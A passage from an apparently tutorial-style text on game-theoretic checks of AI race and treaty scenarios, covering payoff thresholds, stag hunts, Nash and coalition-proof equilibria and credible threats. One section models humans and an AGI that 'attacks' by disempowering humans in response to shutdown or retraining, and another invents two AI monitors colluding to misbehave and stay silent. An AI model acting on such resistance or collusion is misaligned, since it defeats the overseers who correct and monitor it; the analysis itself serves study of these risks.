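which means p has to be above one in nine. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, p has to be above one half. The ranking is the same in both cases, but one treaty survives a great deal of suspicion and the other doesn't.

### Thresholds instead of numbers

In an earlier example, country B could stay in a treaty, for a payoff of 3, or train a large system in secret, which was worth 4 if nobody noticed and 1 if inspectors found out. With a 40 percent chance of detection, B stayed. But the 4 was invented, and a reader who thinks a secret lead is worth 5 would conclude that B defects.

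It is safer to work out how large the prize would have to be. If d is the chance of detection, cheating pays when

gain from undetected cheating ÷ loss from getting caught > d ÷ (1 − d).

At a 40 percent chance of detection, B cheats if the gain is more than two-thirds of the loss. At 80 percent, the gain has to be more than four times the loss, and at 90 percent more than nine times. These thresholds let readers who disagree about the payoffs see where they disagree. They also give an analyst who wants the treaty to hold less room to bias the result, because there is no single number to adjust.

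Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do this for a race between two countries. Each chooses between racing and restraint, which they call a pause. A restrained country can still win, but more slowly and without risk, while a racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, with ruin for both. A safe win is worth 1. The model leaves open the cost of losing control, C, and gives the value of C at which a country changes its choice. If its rival shows restraint, a country should do the same when

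C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))L − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means winner takes all. The risk from racing is r, and L is the country's chance of losing if both make the same choice. The remaining term, σ, stands for technological uncertainty. When it is low, a small advantage in speed nearly decides the race. A similar formula gives the cost at which a country should hold back even if its rival races. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, the formulas give these thresholds:

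| Technological uncertainty | Restraint is best if the rival restrains | Restraint is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 |
| σ = 0.2 | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 |

An analyst who simply set C at 1.2 would conclude that both countries must race if σ is 0.1 but that a treaty could hold if σ is 0.2, and few readers would think to question the value chosen for σ.

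Each player also needs its own threshold. With σ still at 0.2, one country might have a lead that raises its chance of winning to 73 percent when both make the same choice. The leader should hold back whatever its rival does if C is above 0.70, but the country behind should match that restraint only if C is above 1.57. If both put C at 1, the leader holds back and the other country races, an outcome that a story with two interchangeable superpowers would leave out.

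### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

These two games differ only in whether a country would rather race or hold back when its rival holds back, and much of the argument over AI treaties is about that preference.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the payoffs they attribute to supporters of a race and revise them twice. They ask readers to consider only how the numbers rank.

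| Country A's payoff | Supporters' view | After counting catastrophic risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Their first revision accounts for many dangers, including AI takeover, preventive war and misuse by the winner. It makes mutual racing much less attractive but leaves a prisoner's dilemma, because A still gets more by racing whatever B does. Their second revision rests on a narrower doubt about whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Stolen models, sabotage or a close competitor might prevent that. This revision lowers only the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, from 4 to 3, which makes mutual restraint an equilibrium.

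These payoffs only barely support restraint, because A is now indifferent between racing alone and mutual restraint, and racing is still never the worse choice. A stronger case would require racing alone to be worth less than 3, which is plausible because a country that races alone can also lose control of what it builds.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes that case in response to two writers who think a treaty would fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that each side would be too tempted to break out of an agreement, and too afraid that the other would. Hunter Ash, writing on social media, rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons. He argued that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation then keeps the peace. In his view, building a superintelligence is the same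 act as using it, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with.

The essay replies that building nuclear weapons and using them are different games. In its example, building lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. The payoffs for using the weapons are based on the assumption that each side can always retaliate, but less effectively if hit first.

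| Country A's payoff | Building nuclear weapons | Using them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side acts | 0 | 0 |
| Only A acts | 1 | −2 |
| Both act | −1 | −4 |
| Only B acts | −2 | −5 |

Building the weapons is a prisoner's dilemma because A gains by building whether or not B does. Using them is a stag hunt because A prefers peace if B keeps it, but would rather strike if B is going to strike. The essay argues, against Ash, that the AI race closely resembles the game of using the weapons. The threat of retaliation isn't needed to deter a country from building something that may destroy it.

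The essay then sets out payoffs for the AI race. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. The winner gains W if it keeps control of its AI, and the loser then loses the same amount. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, both sides lose D. When both build, each has an even chance of winning. A country whose rival is holding back should do the same if (1 − q)W − qD is below zero, which means

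q > W ÷ (W + D).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, q has to be above 50 percent, roughly Ash's figure, for the game to be a stag hunt. Below that threshold, it is a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, which is Ash's main worry.

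I think the best reply is that losing still affects how countries would play the stag hunt. Suppose doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good. With the same payoffs and an 11 percent chance of doom, a country should hold back only if it is at least 90 percent sure that its rival will. At a 20 percent chance of doom, it needs to be only 44 percent sure, or 55 percent if losing is twice as bad as winning is good. Ash's fear of a secret project therefore doesn't make the game a prisoner's dilemma, but it raises the standard that verification has to meet. The essay calls verification and assurance the hard part.

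Other papers have found races that continue even though everyone expects to end up worse off. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, companies behave this way once there are more than a critical number of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", where coming first has a negative expected value but is still better than coming second. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a serious objection in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a pause only has to change what each side expects of the other.

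A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* questioned the size of W instead. A winner might gain control of the long-term future, and an ageing leader might hope that superintelligence will cure ageing. If winning is twice as good as doom is bad, the threshold rises to 67 percent. The essay's author replied that government leaders aren't thinking about life extension, though heads of AI companies might be. An analyst who treats a company and its government as one player would have to choose whose payoffs to use.

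The dispute is still open. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between America and China, while *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes both games in one model, according to Roussel and colleagues.

The two sides may assume different payoff tables. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, studied the nuclear arms race using both governments' public declarations, a survey of the United States Senate, and a group standing in for Soviet leaders. He concluded that the race was probably a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side preferred mutual disarmament but believed that the other wanted to arm alone. If that is true of an AI race, the game needs two sets of payoffs for each country, its own and those its rival believes it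 has.

### Payoffs taken from the story

Suppose a country in a scenario signs a treaty and keeps it for ten years. An analyst might infer that the country values the treaty highly, assign compliance a payoff of 5, and find that the country would not gain by breaking the treaty. The check could not have failed, because the analyst inferred the payoff from the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

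Frieden describes the same circular reasoning in the study of real governments. If a scholar infers from America's bargaining with Japan that America prefers free trade, that preference can't then explain the bargaining. Behaviour is also a poor guide to preferences because actors choose it for its effect on others. German leaders made many peace offers in the 1930s, and anyone who inferred their preferences from those offers would have wrongly concluded that they wanted peace.

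An analyst who chooses payoffs to fit the story can make any story pass. If every outcome is worth 5 to country B, for example, B can never gain by deviating, even from a strategy of surrendering all its computers to a rival. The analyst can also make the story an equilibrium for all the players at once by giving each a payoff of 1 for the story's ending and 0 for every other outcome.

Nobody would publish payoffs like these, but smaller adjustments are hard to spot. An analyst might find that a government would gain by cheating, remember that it also cares about its reputation, and add 2 to the payoff for compliance. Governments do care about their reputations, but if the analyst thought of this only after the check failed, and added just enough to reverse the result, the new result is not evidence that the government would comply.

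### Two versions of *Romeo and Juliet*

Changing the game tree can create the same problem. The clearest example is the work by Daskalakis and colleagues on *Romeo and Juliet*, in which only the larger of two games rationalized the play.

The researchers built both games from Gemini's answers to their questions. For Juliet's choice after Romeo's banishment, they asked for exactly three options, including some that her family might prefer or that might seem risky or tragic. Gemini answered that she could marry Paris, fake her death or kill herself.

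Game I, the smaller one, starts from that choice. The Gambit program computed its limiting logit equilibrium, a type of Nash equilibrium that is unique in almost all games. In it, Juliet fakes her death and Romeo chooses to live, even if her message never reaches him. Players in equilibrium know each other's strategies, so Romeo knows that Juliet never chooses suicide and can infer that she is alive when he finds her apparently dead.

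Game II puts a chance node before Juliet's choice. Daskalakis and colleagues asked Gemini how likely she was to be overwhelmed with grief, and told it to assume that she would then kill herself. Gemini put the probability at 80 to 90 percent. At 85 percent, she is dead in 85 cases out of 100. She is alive but seems dead to Romeo in only about 5, because she must escape the grief (15 percent), fake her death (50 percent in the equilibrium) and have her message fail (70 percent). A Romeo who gets no message should therefore be about 94 percent sure that she is dead, so he kills himself.

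Game II therefore rationalizes the play, although with these figures the play's events have a probability of only about 5 percent. Juliet's death from grief is much more likely.

By adding grief, the researchers may have discovered something about the play, or they may have repaired a model that had given the wrong answer. There are some reasons to think it was a discovery. In the play, Juliet tells the friar that she will stab herself if he can't help, well before Romeo finds her in the tomb. Adding grief also changes only what Romeo has reason to believe, not his preferences. And the result does not depend on Gemini's high figure. If Romeo would kill himself whenever Juliet was more likely dead than alive, a probability of grief above 26 percent would be enough.

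I still think adding grief is closer to a repair. Suicide was already one of Juliet's options in Game I, and she did better by avoiding it. Game II makes it happen anyway by moving it from her choices to a chance node. An analyst could use the same move to get any player to do almost anything. Daskalakis and colleagues also do not say whether they added grief before or after they saw Game I fail. A simpler explanation is that Shakespeare's Romeo has never heard of the potion, so it does not occur to him that Juliet might be alive. A game that gave him this mistaken belief would rationalize the play without any grief.

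Game II also depends on a coincidence. Only Juliet's first choice is random in its equilibrium, and a player randomises only between options she values equally. Juliet must therefore value marrying Paris exactly as much as a gamble with a 30 percent chance of reunion and a 70 percent chance of disaster. If Paris were slightly more appealing, or the messenger slightly less reliable, she would marry Paris whenever she escaped the grief, and the events of the play would have a probability of zero. Calculating a threshold for Juliet's payoff from the marriage would have shown this immediately.

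Daskalakis and colleagues regard it as an advantage that several games can rationalize one story, since readers disagree about Juliet's motives too. That is reasonable for a play, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know which game it is in. One can test an added event by asking what else it would change. Suppose a scenario's treaty fails the check until its author adds a frightening accident that makes America cautious. If the accident was public, it should have frightened China as well, and probably changed American laws. If nothing else in the story changes, the author probably added the accident only to make the treaty pass the check.

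### Fixing the payoffs in advance

The simplest safeguard is to write down the payoffs before solving the game. The analyst can put the rankings, the thresholds and a sentence of reasoning for each into a dated file, and only then look for profitable deviations. A failed check can sometimes expose a real omission and justify changing a payoff. If so, the analyst should publish both versions, as Daskalakis and colleagues did with their two games, and say what prompted the change. Marking every tie also helps, because a player who is indifferent between its options passes the check whichever one it chooses.

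The payoffs should also rest on evidence from outside the story. Frieden prefers to deduce them from a theory about the actor. For example, if unprofitable firms generally want more protection from imports, one can estimate a firm's trade preferences from its accounts before it starts lobbying. In an AI scenario, one might similarly use a company's cash reserves to estimate how much it would lose from a six-month delay. Frieden admits that there are few such theories for whole countries, and suggests working out a country's preferences from those of the groups within it. Sometimes a plain assumption is enough. He thinks it reasonable to assume that nuclear powers in a major crisis would rank victory without war first, then victory with war, defeat without war and defeat with war.

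Surveys are another source, but the answers can depend on the question. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online experiments, begun in 2019, using variations of an imaginary war with Iran. It found no general human approach to using nuclear weapons, and much depended on the context and the respondent. Public statements have the same weakness that Frieden saw in the German peace offers. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* relies on them to argue that company heads take doom seriously enough for a treaty. It cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more. Those probabilities don't show how bad they think doom would be compared with winning, which also affects the threshold.

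Even good outside evidence leaves the analyst with choices. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers, but note that typical forecasts for human extinction are closer to 5 percent. With a 5 percent risk and σ at 0.2 in their formula, two evenly matched countries would need to put the harm from losing control above 1.21, not 0.76, before restraint became the best reply to restraint. An analyst should run the game with both risk figures.

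Finally, several people should set the payoffs independently, preferably without knowing how the story ends. The analyst can give them the tree with the story's path unmarked and ask them to rank the outcomes for each player. Several runs of one language model are a poor substitute, because they share the same training data, which may include the published scenario. Averaging rankings that differ would hide the disagreement. If four people think China would rather keep a treaty than race alone, and a fifth thinks the opposite, the analyst should solve the game both ways and report that the treaty depends on that comparison.

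## Nash checks in one-shot race models

Once the payoffs are written down, the easiest games to check are those in which each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, so there are no later rounds or threats to consider. Several well-known models of AI races take this form. Their results differ on whether restraint can ever be the best reply to a rival that races, because of assumptions that are easy to overlook.

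### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first of these models. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.8 means a 20 percent chance of disaster.

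A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions, since a team can gain at most one point by dropping all of them.

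Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 both take full precautions, and neither knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each wins half the time, for a payoff of 0.5. If μ is 1, a team that lowers its safety to 0.9 wins 59.5 percent of the time and succeeds in nine-tenths of those cases, for a payoff of 0.536. The deviation is profitable, so full safety is not an equilibrium. If μ is 2, the same cut raises the chance of winning only to 54.9 percent and the payoff falls to 0.494, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety.

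The general rule comes from balancing the two effects of a small cut in safety, ε. With n teams at the same safety level s, the cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. The effects balance when

s = μ ÷ (en),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 1, both settle at a safety level of 0.5. Disaster then happens half the time, and each team's payoff is 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both took full precautions.

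### When information adds to the danger

The result depends on what the teams know about each other. If each team knows only its own skill, weaker teams take more risks to make up for their lower skill. The winner is likely to be reckless only if all the teams are weak.

If all teams know each other's skill, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team and enmity is 1, so losing is worth nothing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.2, and would prefer a nearly 20 percent chance of success to losing. The leader has to lower its own safety to 0.3 to remove that incentive. At an enmity of 0.5, it could choose 0.6, because the rival would get a payoff of 0.3 whether it overtook the leader or let it win.

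The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's skill, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own skill or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters.

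These results assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest that the weaker side can win by luck. Countries that learn they are far apart in capability then compete less, while countries that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. Unless a small lead nearly decides the race, the drop in competition is the larger effect, and the race is safer when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The paper mentions Albert Einstein's remark, printed in Newsweek in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

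When spies in a scenario reveal that two laboratories are level, the writer should decide how much luck matters in their research. If it matters little, both laboratories can be expected to cut corners once they learn they are level, and a story in which they stay careful needs to explain why.

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), each side still acts only once, but the rival moves after seeing whether a laboratory has warned the public. The warning comes with proof of a dangerous capability, which helps defenders prepare. It also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced projects are more likely to find such proof.

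Over a wide range of payoffs, the rival has to randomise between speeding up after a warning and not doing so. If it always sped up, most of the advanced laboratories would keep quiet, the warnings would come mainly from less advanced ones, and speeding up wouldn't be worthwhile. If it never sped up, advanced laboratories would warn freely, and speeding up would be worthwhile again. In an invented example, 60 percent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival finds it worth speeding up if it is at least 40 percent sure that it faces one of them. When the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. If the laboratory gains 1.4 from warning, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a government subsidy raises that gain to 2.1, the rival speeds up after three-quarters of them.

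Ding shows that voluntary warnings still lower the total risk if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. A laboratory that expected a warning to raise the risk would stay silent. A subsidy removes this guarantee because it gives the laboratory another reason to warn.

### A cost that one racer can trigger

Abraham and colleagues, at the American research organisation RAND, reduced the race to two countries that each choose once between "accelerated" development (racing) and "baseline" development (restraint). Exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country still comes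 first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.3, each country has these payoffs:

| Outcome for country 1 | Formula | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only country 1 races | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both restrain | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
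| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| Only country 2 races | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |

The Nash check takes two subtractions. If country 2 shows restraint, country 1 gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by racing, or 1.6 − c here. If country 2 races, country 1 gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by racing too, or 1.6. The loss c cancels in the second subtraction because country 1 suffers it whether or not it races.

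Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

This holds when the cost is 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, but not when the cost is 3, which makes it a stag hunt.

Racing remains an equilibrium however high the cost. At a cost of 1,000, two racing countries get −994 each, and either would get −995.6 by switching to restraint. Switching lowers a country's chance of coming first without reducing the cost, because the other country's racing is enough to trigger all of it. The "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where countries race at an expected loss, arises in a similar way.

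A higher cost c does make restraint easier to reach, though. A country that thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p should also show restraint when p is above 1.6 ÷ c. This threshold is 53 percent at a cost of 3 and 16 percent at a cost of 10.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if two racers created more danger than one. Suppose that a single racer causes only half the cost and a second racer causes the other half. Racing then always adds 1.6 in expected winnings and c/2 in danger, whatever the rival does. If c is below 3.2, racing is the better choice in both cases, and if c is above 3.2, restraint is. The stag hunt disappears, and with it the need for trust. (They also have a version with many rounds, where other reasons for restraint come in.)

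### When restraint beats a racing rival

The thresholds of Roussel and colleagues imply that a country should sometimes hold back even while its rival races. As before, W is the winner's advantage, C is the harm from losing control, σ is technological uncertainty, and the 15 percent risk of catastrophe arises only when the winner raced. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides.

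For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with σ at 0.2, their formulas produce these payoffs:

| Outcome for country 1 | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Only country 1 races | 0.526 | 0.475 | 0.272 |
| Both race | 0.350 | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| Only country 2 races | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.015 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. In the third, restraint is better whatever the rival does (0.500 versus 0.272, and 0.015 versus −0.025), so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

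If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one switches to restraint, it still wins about 32 percent of the time, and those wins carry no risk of catastrophe, so the overall chance falls to about 10 percent. When C is 3, the country gains more from that reduction than it loses by winning less often.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both countries hold back. In Trust, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. In Subversion, the leader holds back while the country behind races. In Preemption, which covers more cases than the prisoner's dilemma, a race is the only stable outcome. For example, suppose the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, σ is 0.1 and C is 2. The leader would hold back if its rival did, but the country behind does better by racing whatever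 the leader does. Knowing this, the leader races too. A critic who checked only whether the leader was tempted to defect would wrongly conclude that the treaty was stable.

The RAND model has no counterpart to Safe Harmony because it charges the cost whenever anyone races. Charging it only when a racing country wins, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, would change the RAND numbers as follows:

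| Outcome for country 1 | Cost if anyone races | Cost only if a racer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 |
| Only country 1 races | 7.6 − c | 7.6 − 0.7c |
| Both race | 6 − c | 6 − c |
| Only country 2 races | 4.4 − c | 4.4 − 0.7c |

In the right-hand column, restraint is the best reply to restraint when c is above 2.3, and the best reply to racing when c is above 5.3. When c is 6, a country facing a racing rival gets 0.2 by holding back and 0 by racing. This change alone makes mutual restraint the only equilibrium.

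Which rule is more realistic depends on what the danger is. If the first system to arrive determines the outcome, only the winner's care matters. If the danger is a war that breaks out during the race, the winner's care comes too late to prevent it. Roussel and colleagues also concede that a country that loses the race might still build its own, less careful system. A restrained winner would then need some way to stop it.

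The result also requires a restrained country to have a chance of winning. This assumption is reasonable if restraint means careful development, but harder to accept for a moratorium, the policy the result is meant to support, because a country that has really stopped work can't beat one that is still developing AI. If we set the restrained country's chance of winning to zero, holding back no longer prevents any catastrophe, and mutual racing is an equilibrium at any C, as it is in the RAND model. A scenario writer who relies on Safe Harmony therefore has to say what a government is still building during the pause.

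The 15 percent figure affects speed as well as danger, because the model gives a racing country a smaller speed advantage when it takes a smaller risk. For the two evenly matched countries, lowering the risk to 5 percent raises the cost at which restraint becomes the best reply to restraint, but lowers the cost at which restraint becomes the best reply to racing from 2.16 to 1.70. The range of costs that produces the Trust world therefore shrinks from both ends. To represent reckless development as very fast but only slightly risky, an analyst would have to separate speed from risk in the model.

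### Humans and AGI as the players

One-shot games can also represent a conflict between people and the AI they build. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humans and AGI as two players that can each attack or ignore the other. The AGI's goals differ somewhat from ours, and it could win a fight but isn't certain to. Humans attack by shutting the AGI down or retraining it, while the AGI attacks by permanently disempowering humans.

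Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks, 5,000 if it attacks alone, 1,000 if both attack and 0 if only the other attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Humans gain from attacking even a peaceful AGI because the company that owns it could use the same computers to run a replacement that better serves the company's goals. Threatening the AGI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects humans to shut it down.

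One possible remedy is a set of basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein model these as a transfer that humans make to the AGI when they exploit it and it obeys. If the transfer is 1,500, an exploited AGI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, while humans facing an obedient AGI get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. The only equilibrium is then for humans to exploit and the AGI to obey. However, if humans became kinder and stopped exploiting the AGI, it would do better by attacking.

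The transfer solution is also fragile. The AGI obeys only if the transfer is more than 1,000, and humans prefer this to leaving the AGI alone only if they have more than 3,000 left afterwards. Both conditions can hold only if attacking alone is worth more than 4,000. If it is worth 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer solves it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AGIs should be able to own property, make enforceable contracts and sue for damages. For example, an AGI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking.

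| One side's payoff | Without contracts | After 1,667 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3,000 | 5,001 |
| Only this side attacks | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only the other side attacks | 0 | 0 |

Peace is now an equilibrium, but so is war, because a side that trades with an attacker gets nothing. Salib and Goldstein call the result a stag hunt. If the two sides expect 1,667 exchanges, trading is the better choice only for a side that is at least 99.9 percent sure the other intends peace, but that threshold falls to 17 percent if they expect twice as many. Salib and Goldstein suggest building that confidence by granting the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to demand them and humans are visibly giving something up.

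The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, however much it earned from trade beforehand. If an AGI could keep those earnings, only the trade still to come would give it a reason not to attack. The plan also fails if humans eventually have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that a superior AI might still hire people for tasks that would take it away from more valuable work, just as a lawyer might pay an accountant to do a tax return that she could do faster herself. But they grant that this isn't guaranteed, since an AI can copy itself and may not run short of time.

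*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models humans choosing whether to trust an AGI or pre-empt it. Whether a peaceful equilibrium exists depends only on the AGI's incentives, since it must be worse off if it starts a fight. If it is, humans have no reason to shut down a useful system. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans do have a reason, because they might replace the system with a better one. So whether the company has a replacement ready matters in a scenario, even if the AI is peaceful.

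### How much a player would gain

A Nash check gives a yes-or-no answer, which can hide how close the result was. In the RAND game, a country that abandons mutual restraint gains 1.6 − c, where c is the harm from a global catastrophe. If c is 1.5, the country gains 0.1 by racing and mutual restraint fails the check, but if c is 1.7, it loses 0.1 and mutual restraint passes. Nobody can estimate the harm from a global catastrophe precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

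Game theorists call a set of strategies an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Mutual restraint at a cost of 1.5 is a 0.1-equilibrium, so a modest fine for cheating, or the expense of hiding a data centre, would be enough to sustain it. At a cost of 0.2, the gain from cheating is 1.4, which is too large for such small deterrents to offset.

The size of ε means nothing without a scale, since multiplying every payoff by 100 also multiplies ε by 100. In the story, the first country to build AGI gets 8 more than the other. Compared with that difference, a gain of 0.1 is about 1 percent. If the payoffs only rank the outcomes, though, the size of a gain has no meaning.

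A small incentive to defect can still have large consequences. When the cost is 1.5, a country gains only 0.1 by racing, but if both countries race, each ends up with 4.5 instead of 6. The same is true in the safety race. With two teams, an enmity of 1, μ at 1 and no information about skill, a team that leaves full safety can raise its payoff by at most 0.044, from 0.5 to 0.544. Full safety is therefore quite close to an equilibrium by this measure, but the actual equilibrium has a 50 percent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams could reach that equilibrium through a ratchet, with each team lowering its precautions slightly in response to the others.

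A story in which both laboratories stay careful is therefore believable if something outweighs that 0.044 gain, such as the risk that engineers would resign over a cut in safety. The analyst should report both the gain and whatever in the story counts against it.

### Deviating together

A Nash check also misses changes that pay only if several players make them together. In the RAND game with a cost of 3, mutual racing passes the check because a country that stops alone sees its payoff fall from 3 to 1.4. If both stop, each country's payoff rises from 3 to 6. Abraham and colleagues note that neither country can do better by changing alone, but both would benefit from changing together.

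A stricter test is whether an outcome is a strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains. With a cost of 3, mutual restraint passes, since any change leaves at least one country with less than 6, but mutual racing fails. With a cost of 1, no outcome passes. Two racing countries would both gain by stopping, and either would then gain by starting again.

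The strict test therefore rejects some outcomes because of agreements that the parties would break at once. Coalition-proof equilibrium counts a joint deviation only if no smaller group within it would want to deviate again. Mutual racing passes this test when the cost is 1 but fails when the cost is 3. A scenario that ends a race with a single summit meeting is plausible when the cost is 3, because both countries have a reason to keep the agreement. When the cost is 1, the meeting also has to produce some form of enforcement. The agreements that Armstrong and colleagues suggest for moving teams away from a dangerous equilibrium need enforcement too, because at full safety each team could still gain up to 0.044 by deviating.

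Joint deviations can also break an arrangement that everyone else wants to keep. In an invented example, a company has two AI systems watch each other. Each gets 2 for behaving well and reporting what it sees, whatever the other does. If one misbehaves and the other reports it, the offender gets 0. If both misbehave and stay silent, each gets 3. Good behaviour passes the Nash check because a system that misbehaves alone falls from 2 to 0. But both systems gain if they switch together, and neither would then want to go back. Anyone whose scenario depends on this safeguard has to explain what stops the systems from colluding.

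Checking every group becomes impractical as the number of players grows, since ten players can form 1,013 groups of two or more. Players who can communicate privately and want similar things are a sensible place to start. Sometimes the analyst can avoid the problem by redefining the players. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies of an AI with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best described as a single decision-maker. If the two monitors are such copies, the analyst can model them as one player, and an ordinary Nash check will find the collusion.

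## Credible threats and subgame perfection

One-shot games leave out threats, but many scenarios depend on them. For example, a government might keep to a treaty because its rival has threatened to bomb its data centres if it doesn't, so the rival never has to act. A Nash check passes this story too easily, because planning to bomb doesn't lower the rival's payoff if it never has to carry out the plan. The check passed the earlier example, in which America planned to attack even a China that had stolen nothing, for the same reason.

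### An empty threat

Suppose country A chooses between restraint and racing. If A races, country B sees this and either strikes A's data centres or lets the race continue. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first.

| | B's plan: strike if A races | B's plan: let it pass |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A races | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, A holds back and B plans to strike if A races. Racing would cut A's payoff from 2 to 0, and B gets 3 whatever it plans, because it never has to move if A holds back. In the other equilibrium, A races and B doesn't strike.

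Backward induction can distinguish credible threats from empty ones. The analyst finds the best choice at each of the last decisions in the tree, then works back to the start, assuming that players will make those choices. If A has already raced, B gets 0 by striking and 1 by letting it pass, so B would let it pass, and its threat to strike is empty. A can work this out, so it compares 4 for racing with 2 for restraint, and races.

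B would carry out the threat only if striking were worth more to it than letting the race continue. How much B values A's restraint makes no difference, because once A has raced, B gets 0 by striking and 1 by doing nothing, whether it values that restraint at 3 or 300. A threat in a scenario is therefore not credible just because the issue is vital to the country making it.

### Subgames and single changes

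A subgame is a part of the tree that could be a game by itself. It begins at a single decision node, includes everything that can follow, and never separates nodes that a player can't tell apart. The whole tree is also a subgame. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed that strategies should form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. Such strategies are called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the example, B's decision after A races is a subgame with one player, and striking is not an equilibrium there.

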